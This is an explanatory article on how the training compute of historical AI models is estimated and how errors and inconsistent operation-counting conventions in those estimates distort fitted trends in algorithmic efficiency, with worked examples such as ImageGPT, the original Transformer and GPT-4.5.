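# Measurement error in historical training compute and its effect on estimated AI efficiency trends

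## Training compute and the efficiency trends fitted to it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A small vision network from 2010 took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4× per year since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates growth of about 5× per year for the most compute-intensive models.

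As developers have found better algorithms and training data, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. The rate of this decline matters for AI forecasting because it affects how soon a lab with modest hardware can match what a rich lab did a year or two earlier. Most estimates of the rate come from records of past models. These records need a compute figure for every model, but developers often don't publish one, so outsiders reconstruct it. Errors in the reconstructed figures can distort the estimated rate.

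### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

A language model's training compute depends mostly on how big the model is and how much text it trains on. Size means the number of parameters, N, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Text comes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The usual shortcut for compute, C, multiplies the two:

C ≈ 6ND

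The 6 comes from counting the operations per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights coding model, explains that this takes about twice as many operations because it needs gradients for the inputs as well as for the parameters. That adds 4N, for a total of about 6N per token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) operations, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

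The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and was always an approximation. The paper's parameter count, N, excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. The rule leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) compares tokens with one another, because that part was small in the models studied. It also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token.

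### Loss, effective compute and doubling time

The standard measure of raw language modelling is the cross-entropy loss, L. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, e^L, expresses the same information on another scale, and lower is better for both. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the score of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens.

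Benchmarks are the main alternative, but a single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models reach its maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Efficiency depends on the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date, so a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

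Papers report the speed of efficiency progress either as a multiple per year or as a doubling time. The efficiency rate, g, is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed performance. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, g is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Efficiency doubles once the logarithm has fallen by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which takes 0.69/1.10 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. By the same arithmetic, 10× per year is a doubling time of 3.6 months. Conversely, a doubling time of 8.4 months is 2.7× per year, which people tend to round to 3×.

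### A line through models of equal performance

One way to estimate g is to pick a performance level, find models that reached it at different dates, and plot the log of their training compute against the date. The slope of the fitted line is −g. Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI's newsletter.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a typical example. For each capability level, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that used less training compute than any earlier model at or above that level, and fitted a line to them. The median slope is 16× per year, while a mean that gives more weight to the levels he trusted is about 60×.

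This method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, but very few models land on any one level, so each line is fitted to only a handful of points. Ho and colleagues tried it on their capability scale, with windows 0.3 units wide and a minimum of three models per line, and got estimates from 2× to 400× per year, with a median around 10×. They also give an example of an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or roughly 240 million times, per year.

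### A regression on compute and date

The other approach uses all the models at once, whatever their performance, and fits an equation that relates performance to compute and date. The simplest equation that does the job is

y = a + βx + δt + e

Here y is performance on a scale where higher is better, such as the negative logarithm of loss, x is the natural log of training compute, and t is the date in years. The constant a sets the starting level, and e is the residual. The scaling exponent β is the performance gained per unit of log compute with algorithms held fixed, and the date coefficient δ is the performance gained per year with compute held fixed.

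The efficiency rate follows in one step. A model released a year later gets δ more performance from the same compute. To come back down to the original performance, x has to fall by δ/β. So

g = δ/β

An error in β therefore changes g even if δ is exactly right. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues first estimated β within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the recipe stays the same and only the scale varies, and got an average of 0.168. They then estimated how fast the rest of the performance rose among models at the capability frontier, which came to 0.297 units per year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6× per year. Using the LLaMA 3.1 family's β of 0.12 instead raises the rate to 12× per year.

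In practice it's worse than that, because δ doesn't stay put when β moves. Let γ be the yearly growth in log compute. Performance then rises by βγ + δ per year in total. That total is fairly easy to read off the data, and a larger β leaves less of it for δ. Solving for the efficiency rate gives

g = (total yearly rise in y)/β − γ

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this form directly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their y is the log of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimate about 3.5× per year, but urge caution about this estimate because their β comes from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

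The formula also roughly accounts for the spread in the *Rosetta Stone* results. Frontier capability on that scale rises 0.55 units per year, and Epoch AI puts compute growth at 4.4× per year (γ ≈ 1.48). With these values, a β of 0.168 gives 6× per year. The LLaMA 2 family's β of 0.20 gives about 3.6×, and the LLaMA 3.1 family's β of 0.12 gives about 22×. Ho and colleagues report 4× and 20× for those two families. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

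β is hard to estimate because later models are both bigger and better designed. The regression can separate β from δ only through models that used unusually much or little compute for their date. Ho and colleagues' simple regression on compute and date gave a rate of 20× per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7× to 40×. When they instead estimated β from all models with no date term, β absorbed some of the algorithmic progress and came out at 0.22. The rate then dropped to between 2.7× and 3.5× per year, depending on which models count as the frontier.

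### The Ho et al. (2024) model

The estimate that most later work starts from is that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Their equation is more elaborate. It begins with a scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually known as the Chinchilla law, which splits the loss into a floor E that no model can get below, a term that shrinks as the model gets bigger, and a term that shrinks as the data grows. Ho and colleagues let both terms shrink with time as well:

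L = E + A · N^(−β_N) · exp(−δ_N · t) + B · D^(−β_D) · exp(−δ_D · t)

The symbols here follow the simple regression rather than the paper's own notation. There are now two scaling exponents, β_N for parameters and β_D for data, and two yearly rates, δ_N and δ_D. A and B are constants. Each term has its own doubling time, found the same way as before:

T_N = (β_N/δ_N) · ln 2 and T_D = (β_D/δ_D) · ln 2

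Since compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so they combine like this:

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

With the paper's fitted values of β_N = 0.068 and δ_N = 0.004, parameter efficiency takes about 12 years to double. With β_D = 0.040 and δ_D = 0.036, data efficiency takes about 9 months. Together they give a doubling time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), though the later conference version puts it at 6.1 months. The combined effect is much steadier than its split between parameters and data. Neither δ_N nor δ_D differs significantly from zero, and across resampled versions of the data, when one goes up the other goes down, so the fit doesn't show that nearly all progress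 came from using data better.

The sample started as more than 400 language models with scores on three collections of test text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The records came from around 200 papers, plus 25 models that the team evaluated. About 231 models, dated 2012 to 2023, had the perplexity, publication date, N and D that the equation needs. The main analysis keeps at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 more. The team compared around 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose drops the floor E, which the data couldn't determine, and gives each test collection its own A and B.

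This equation contains a model's parameter count N and token count D, so an error in either directly affects the fit. Compute isn't in the equation and is calculated only afterwards, using the 6ND rule.

The fitted exponents look low. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) drops the floor and the parameter term and takes logs, which turns the equation into the simple regression with log data in place of log compute. He then compares the fitted β_D of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. If δ_D and the experiments are right, the efficiency rate is too high by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and there are other possible reasons for the gap. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of compute in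 their sample, most of which lies where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to distinguish.

Whitfill's own explanation is that labs decide how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Data and unrecorded algorithm quality may therefore be correlated, in which case the regression attributes the effect of one to the other. In his simulations, which use the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45% per year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation is 0.5 and as 93% when it is −0.5. This bias would remain even if every N and D were accurate.

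Another assumption is that g is the same at every scale of compute, which is probably false. Extrapolating the 2024 trend gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× in roughly a decade. In small-scale experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100× of that gain. They estimate a gain of about 3,360× for the whole period, most of it from the switch to transformers, which improves efficiency more when models use more compute.

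### The current range of estimates

Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI gathers the main estimates. They mostly reflect pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because little is public about the compute used in later stages.

| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss regressed on N, D and date | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.5× to 64× |
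| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Total rise divided by β, minus γ | 3× | 7.6 months | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | β from model families | 6× | 4.6 months | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 2.8 months | 7× to 40× |
| MIRI | Lines at fixed capability, plus judgement | 20× | 2.8 months | 2× to 200× |

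The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are 95% confidence intervals, MIRI's is an 80% interval around a personal forecast, and the 2× to 400× range is just the spread between the lowest and highest lines.

Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though he says he might guess differently on another day. He thinks the uncertainty comes mainly from a shortage of good data. Each model in the dataset needs a release date, a capability score that is still meaningful years later, and a compute figure, but "in practice we often don't know the training compute".

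## How past models' compute is estimated and how large the errors are

Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of compute figures. It lists 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them (38%), according to *Records*, the guide to its fields. Developers reported some of these figures. For the others, Epoch AI's staff count the operations from the model's design and training data, or multiply the time the chips ran by their speed. If the developer has published too little for either method, the staff infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

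The database's coverage is thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. When a model family comes in several sizes, the database tends to include the one that used the most compute. This is a problem for efficiency estimates, because families trained with one recipe at several sizes provide the best evidence on the scaling exponent β.

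### Reported figures and operation counts

When a model's training compute has been reported, Epoch AI records that figure unchanged, but such reports are scarce for the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. Only one of the figures, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement.

If the developer has published the design and the amount of data, Epoch AI prefers to count operations. The steps come from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of the database's documentation:

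1. Count the connections in the network and double them, which gives the operations in a forward pass.
2. Multiply by three to include the backward pass.
3. Multiply by the number of training examples and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

For a dense transformer, this is the 6ND rule. In other networks, the number of connections can differ greatly from the number of parameters. A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, reuses each parameter at many positions in the image, so it has far more connections than parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, so only the connections in those subnetworks count.

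The factor of three is also approximate, since the backward pass doesn't always take twice as many operations as the forward pass. Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives ratios from 1 to 3, depending on the layer and on how many examples the network processes between updates. The multiplier for a single layer can therefore range from 2 to 4, although 3 is about right for most large networks.

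When Epoch AI needs more detail, it adds up the operations layer by layer, using a formula for each type of layer. Mistakes in these formulas can be large. For a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, the formula in *Estimation* multiplies by the image's area twice, instead of by the image's area and the filter's area. The 2022 guide gives the correct formula in its table but uses the wrong one in a worked example with 400 × 400 pixel images and 5 × 5 filters. This makes the layer's count 6,400 times too high and the example network's total about 700 times too high. The error matters little for language-model trends, because the network is imaginary and most language models have no convolutional layers. But an estimate made with that formula would be wrong by far more than any error range Epoch AI attaches to its records.

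### Chip-time, peak speed and utilisation

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves. It's always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Only 63 models in the database (2%) have a recorded value, so estimators have to guess it for the rest.

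The 2022 guide lists some actual utilisation rates. GPT-3 ran at about 25% and Google's LaMDA at 56.5%, while a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximise utilisation got 43% to 52%. Assuming 40% for every model would overestimate GPT-3's compute by a factor of 1.6 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.4, which are small errors by the standards of this field.

Guessing the number format wrong can cause a larger error. Chips work faster with 16-bit numbers (FP16) than with 32-bit numbers (FP32), and papers often don't mention which they used. The guide recommends assuming FP32 for models from before 2019 and FP16 for later large models from companies. For the chips researchers commonly used in 2018, average peak speed was about 12 times as high in FP16 as in FP32. If a paper doesn't name the chip, the guide suggests using the average peak speed of chips in that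 year's papers, based on a sample of 35 publications.

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates images one pixel at a time. OpenAI wrote that the version called iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an NVIDIA chip. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the 2,500 days come from OpenAI. The peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second is NVIDIA's figure for FP16 on tensor cores, the parts of the chip designed for multiplying matrices. OpenAI didn't report using FP16 or tensor cores, but Epoch AI assumed it used both because the model was large, recent and built by a company. Epoch AI also assumed a utilisation of 0.3, the bottom of its usual 0.3–0.4 range, because tensor cores are hard to use at full capacity.

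We can check this by counting operations, because *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, gives the details of the same model. It has 1,362 million parameters. One sentence in the paper has "1.4M" instead, and copying that figure would make the estimate about a thousand times too small. Training took a million steps with 128 images each, and each image was either 32 × 32 or 48 × 48 tokens, depending on the version. The 6ND rule then gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the smaller images and 2.4 × 10^21 for the larger ones. The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, which would add 11% for the smaller images and 25% for the larger ones by Epoch AI's layer formulas.

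So the hardware estimate is three to seven times the operation count. For both to be right, the chips must have run at only 4% to 11% of their tensor-core peak. Perhaps OpenAI used slower arithmetic. The V100-days might also cover more than one run, because Chen and colleagues tried several learning rates in turn. Or they might be a conversion from other hardware, since the paper's introduction mentions 2,048 TPU cores (Google's chips). Whatever the reason, the operation count looks more trustworthy here, because it uses published numbers and doesn't depend on a utilisation figure.

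### Three figures for one Transformer

Even a well-documented model can end up with several compute figures. The original transformer comes from a 2017 paper on machine translation by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*. For the larger of their two main models, the available methods give these results:

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count | 7.0 × 10^18 |
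| 6ND rule | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Vaswani and colleagues' hardware figure | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The highest is 3.3 times the lowest, and most of the spread has a simple explanation.

Epoch AI's count is too low because it uses the wrong input size for the attention layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. Every head receives all 1,024 numbers that represent a token and reduces them to 64, but Epoch AI used 64 as the input size as well. With the correct input size, an attention layer needs about 8.5 million operations per token instead of 2.6 million, and the total rises to 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, within 3% of the 6ND figure.

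Epoch AI used the same layer sizes to count the model's parameters and got 210 million. This is close to the published 213 million only because two errors roughly cancel, so the match doesn't confirm Epoch AI's description of the model. The wrong input size removes roughly 50 million parameters from the attention layers. Epoch AI also counted three separate vocabulary matrices, which adds roughly 50 million back, because Vaswani and colleagues used one matrix for all three purposes.

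The 6ND figure depends on reading the batch size correctly. A training step used about 25,000 source tokens and, counted separately, 25,000 target tokens (the translation). Over 300,000 steps that makes 7.5 billion of each. It's tempting to set D to the combined 15 billion, but that would count most of the work twice. Source tokens pass through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, and each of these is roughly half of the network. A source token and its target token together use about as many operations as one token passing through the whole model, so D should be 7.5 billion:

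6 × (213 × 10^6) × (7.5 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Using the combined total would give 1.9 × 10^19. This is wrong but closer to the developers' own figure, so someone comparing the two could easily think it was right.

The developers' figure of 2.3 × 10^19 operations comes from the hardware method, with almost no allowance for utilisation. The model trained for 3.5 days on eight NVIDIA P100 chips, and Vaswani and colleagues multiplied that time by 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip. They describe this speed as an estimate of "sustained" capacity, but it's close to the P100's peak. If the model really needed 9.6 × 10^18 operations, the chips ran at about 42% of that speed, which is a typical rate. The developers' figure is therefore closer to the chips' maximum capacity over 3.5 days than to the compute actually used.

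Reported figures may not be the safest, even though they come from the people who trained the model. In this case, copying the paper's number would have overstated the compute by a factor of 2.4. Reports also differ in what they count as an operation, which can introduce another factor of two.

### How closely the two methods agree

In the 2022 guide, Epoch AI applied both operation counting and the hardware method to a few models with enough published detail, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The two methods agree more closely for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 1.72 million chip-hours at an assumed utilisation of 0.40, and the 6ND rule for counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23, a difference of 9%.

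This comparison is good evidence for well-documented models but weaker evidence for the rest, because it can only include models whose developers published the design, the data, the chips and the training time. Those are also the models whose compute is easiest to estimate. Even so, the gap for ImageGPT was well above 1.7, although its details were public.

Measuring the operations directly would settle many of these disputes, but outsiders can't do that for a finished run. Epoch AI tried several profilers, which track the operations a network performs as it runs, and found none that handled full training reliably. Most of the problems were with the backward pass.

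### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Many leading developers publish neither the size of their models nor the hardware they used. Epoch AI estimates the compute of these models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the score of the model in question on each curve and takes the median of these estimates. Where possible, it combines this with evidence about the developer's hardware.

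Newer models get better scores from the same training compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute of new ones. To limit this, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute when answering questions. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models, because algorithmic progress would probably have made the estimate too high.

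Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and predicting it from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest published error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Five of the seven published predictions were too high, though seven is too few to establish a bias.

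A tougher test would be for developers to disclose the compute of closed models after outsiders had estimated it. Anthropic has come closest, but it disclosed costs rather than FLOP. Epoch AI had estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI converted a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark estimate for 3.5 Sonnet would fall within that range, but so would a figure a third as large or nearly three times as large.

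The method does worse on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and for which benchmarks gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a data centre, that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. If this hardware-based estimate is right, the benchmark figure is too low by a factor of two to nine.

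One likely reason is that benchmarks reflect only the compute that raised a model's scores. A very large training run that raises scores less than expected will look like a smaller run. Epoch AI advises against using benchmark-based compute estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, since the estimates are themselves calculated from benchmark scores.

### GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Epoch AI used the hardware method to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI didn't publish the inputs, so Epoch AI took rough values for the training time and the chips from second-hand reports.

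Errors in an estimate like this can carry over to other figures. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, because the older and weaker Inflection-2 had already used that much.

Epoch AI had more information about Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3's training, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. At 30–50% utilisation, that would be 2.7 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need a utilisation of around 56%, or some use of faster, lower-precision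 arithmetic.

GPT-5's training compute is even harder to estimate. In a 2025 newsletter article, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but called the exact numbers uncertain. It roughly estimated that new post-training methods, which teach models to reason, let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its view, competition left OpenAI too little time to run the experiments and collect the specialised data needed to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI probably applied them to a smaller one. The argument is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's incentives and doesn't give a precise FLOP figure.

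The absurd efficiency gain implied by the line through Grok 4 and GPT-5 therefore rests on two compute figures that neither developer published.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades most records "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, each grade has stood for a 90% confidence interval. That interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for Confident values, 10 for Likely and about 31 for Speculative.

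To use the grades in a regression, it helps to convert them into standard deviations. Suppose the errors in the logarithm of compute follow a normal distribution. A 90% interval then reaches 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle. For an interval of ±k×, the standard deviation in orders of magnitude is

σ = log₁₀(k) / 1.645

For the Likely grade, k is 10 and log₁₀(k) is 1, so σ is 0.61. Multiplying by 2.303 converts σ to natural logs, which the regressions use.

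| Grade | 90% interval | σ, orders of magnitude | σ, natural log | One σ as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 0.29 | 0.67 | 2× |
| Likely | ±10× | 0.61 | 1.40 | 4× |
| Speculative | ±31× | 0.91 | 2.09 | 8× |

These errors are large compared with the trends researchers want to measure. The natural log of training compute grows by about 1.48 per year, so a one-standard-deviation error in a Likely record is nearly as large as a year's growth. Regression bias depends on σ², which is about ten times as large for a Speculative record as for a Confident one.

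If the benchmark method's errors are also normal, its average error of 2.2× corresponds to a σ of about 0.43 orders of magnitude, making it less accurate than the Confident grade and more accurate than Likely. That average comes from models with published compute, however, and the GPT-4.5 comparison suggests that errors can be larger for closed models.

The grades are judgements about how an estimate was made. A record is Confident if the developer reported everything or if only the utilisation was guessed, since a wrong guess between 0.3 and 0.5 adds little error. Missing information about the number format can lower a record's grade to Likely. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. Its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used tensor cores, and this alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. ImageGPT's hardware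 estimate lacks the same information. Estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually Speculative.

The normal distribution is a convenient approximation. Confident records include exact figures, figures based on a guessed utilisation, and probably a few with undetected mistakes like the ones in the Transformer example. Most of the real errors are therefore probably smaller than the table implies, with occasional much larger ones.

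Some Speculative intervals also look too wide. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of this grade, and a factor of 31 either way would put its compute between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Few people who follow the field would find either end plausible. The bottom is less than Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model, and the top is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out over two years after GPT-4.

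Each grade also covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together, and describes whichever recorded value is least certain. If a developer reports its exact compute but describes its data only as "trillions" of tokens, the record could be graded Likely or Speculative even though the compute figure is exact. Compute is usually the least certain of the three, so the grade often describes it fairly. In general, though, the σ in the table is an upper bound on the error in compute, and a regression that weights records by grade will give too little weight to some accurate compute figures.

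Of the 3,731 models, 3,535 have an entry in the confidence field, but the documentation doesn't say how many models have each grade. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models, which uses slightly different labels, gives some idea of how precise the estimates are for frontier models. Epoch AI called 9 of the list's 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative, and gave no number for 8 of the speculative ones. GPT-4 is low-precision on this list, so the labels don't exactly match the database's grades.

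## Inconsistent rules for counting operations

Two people who know everything about a training run can still record different compute figures for it, because the rules for counting operations differ. These are the main choices, with the size of the gap each can cause:

| Choice | Larger total ÷ smaller total | What the ratio depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A multiply-add is two operations, or one | 2 | Nothing |
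| Forward and backward passes, or forward only | 3 | Almost nothing |
| Peak chip speed with sparsity, or without | 2 | The chip (hardware estimates only) |
| Operations weighted by precision, or all equal | 2 for 16-bit against 32-bit | The number format |
| Embedding and output layers in, or out | 1.01 to 10 | Model size and vocabulary |
| Attention between tokens in, or out | 1.01 to over 3 | Context length and model width |
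| Total parameters, or active ones only | Can exceed 10 | The share of experts each token uses |
| Recomputed operations in, or out | 1 to 1.33 | Memory-saving settings |

### Factors of two and three

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes mnk multiplications and almost as many additions. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one fused step, so some people count mnk operations and others count 2mnk. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, calls this the most common cause of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers. Chipmakers typically count each fused step as two operations when they quote peak speeds. Epoch AI and the 6ND rule use the same convention.

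Software labels make the confusion worse. An early version of *THOP*, a tool for counting a network's operations, lists 0.71 billion "FLOPs" for passing one image through AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Another tool, *flops-counter.pytorch*, lists 0.72 billion multiply-accumulates (another name for multiply-adds) for the same network, so *THOP*'s "FLOPs" are multiply-adds. Epoch AI's rule would give about 1.4 billion FLOPs. When Epoch AI tested several counting tools, three seemed to treat a fused multiply-add as one operation.

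These counts also cover only a forward pass, and leaving out the backward pass makes the total about three times too small. The exact factor is slightly below three because the first layer doesn't need gradients for its inputs. Epoch AI found that this layer's backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. Multiplying a per-image count of multiply-adds by the number of training images therefore gives about a sixth of the actual number of training operations.

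Estimates based on hardware can also differ by a factor of two, depending on which peak speed they use. The data sheet for NVIDIA's H100 gives a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only with structured sparsity, where half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, for which the peak is 989 trillion. Using the higher speed with a normal utilisation rate doubles the estimate.

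How to account for numerical precision is more a matter of definition. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, and it counts integer operations for some older models. Weighting operations by their number of bits would halve the figure for a 16-bit run. Because developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training around 2019, weighting would lower the compute figures for later models, and some apparent growth in compute would instead count as efficiency progress. Either rule is valid, but a dataset has to apply the same one throughout.

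### Layers, experts and recomputed operations

A language model's embedding layer turns each token into a vector, and its output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer has one vector per vocabulary entry, and some models use the same matrix for both. But the embedding layer only looks up a vector, so Epoch AI counts zero operations for it, while the output layer does a full matrix multiplication.

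The best N for the 6ND rule therefore includes the output layer but not the embedding layer. The total parameter count is about right for a model that uses one matrix for both layers, but too high by one vocabulary matrix for a model that uses two. Kaplan and colleagues left out both layers, so their count is too low.

How much this matters depends on the size of the model. A vocabulary matrix grows in proportion to the model's width (the length of its vectors), while the rest of the network grows with roughly the cube of the width, because bigger models also have more layers. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted this relation to the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study:

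total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N here excludes the embedding parameters. At N = 10 million, the embeddings double the total. At 1 billion they add 5%, and at 10 billion only 1%.

The attention operations that 6ND leaves out depend on the context length, n, which is the number of tokens the model processes together. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so its forward pass takes 24d² operations per token. Comparing a token with n others and combining the results takes a further 4nd operations. In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, on average half the context, so the extra work is 2nd. The ratio is

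2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

For a model of width 4,096, attention adds 8% to the 6ND count at a context of 4,096 tokens and 260% at 128,000. The 6ND rule would therefore miss almost three-quarters of the operations at the longer length. Some people count every pair of tokens, including those the model ignores, which doubles these percentages. The 11% and 25% figures for ImageGPT arose this way. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a scaling study of models for satellite data, leaves attention out of its compute axis because its sequences have at most 16 tokens and attention is below 1% of the total.

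Mixture-of-experts models can produce a much larger gap. If a model has 400 billion parameters but each token passes through only 20 billion of them, using the total in 6ND gives 20 times the actual training compute. Someone who copies the parameter count from a model's name or announcement may well copy the total.

To save memory, developers often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds 2ND operations to the usual 6ND, an increase of a third. Whether the total should include these operations depends on its purpose, because they use chip time but don't change what the model learns. A hardware estimate includes them unless its utilisation figure leaves them out.

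### When a counting rule changes a trend

Doubling every compute figure in a dataset does not change the estimated efficiency rate. In the regression of performance on log compute and date, doubling adds ln 2 to every x and lowers the constant a by β ln 2. β and δ stay the same, so g does too. On a plot of models with equal performance, the fitted line moves up but keeps the same slope.

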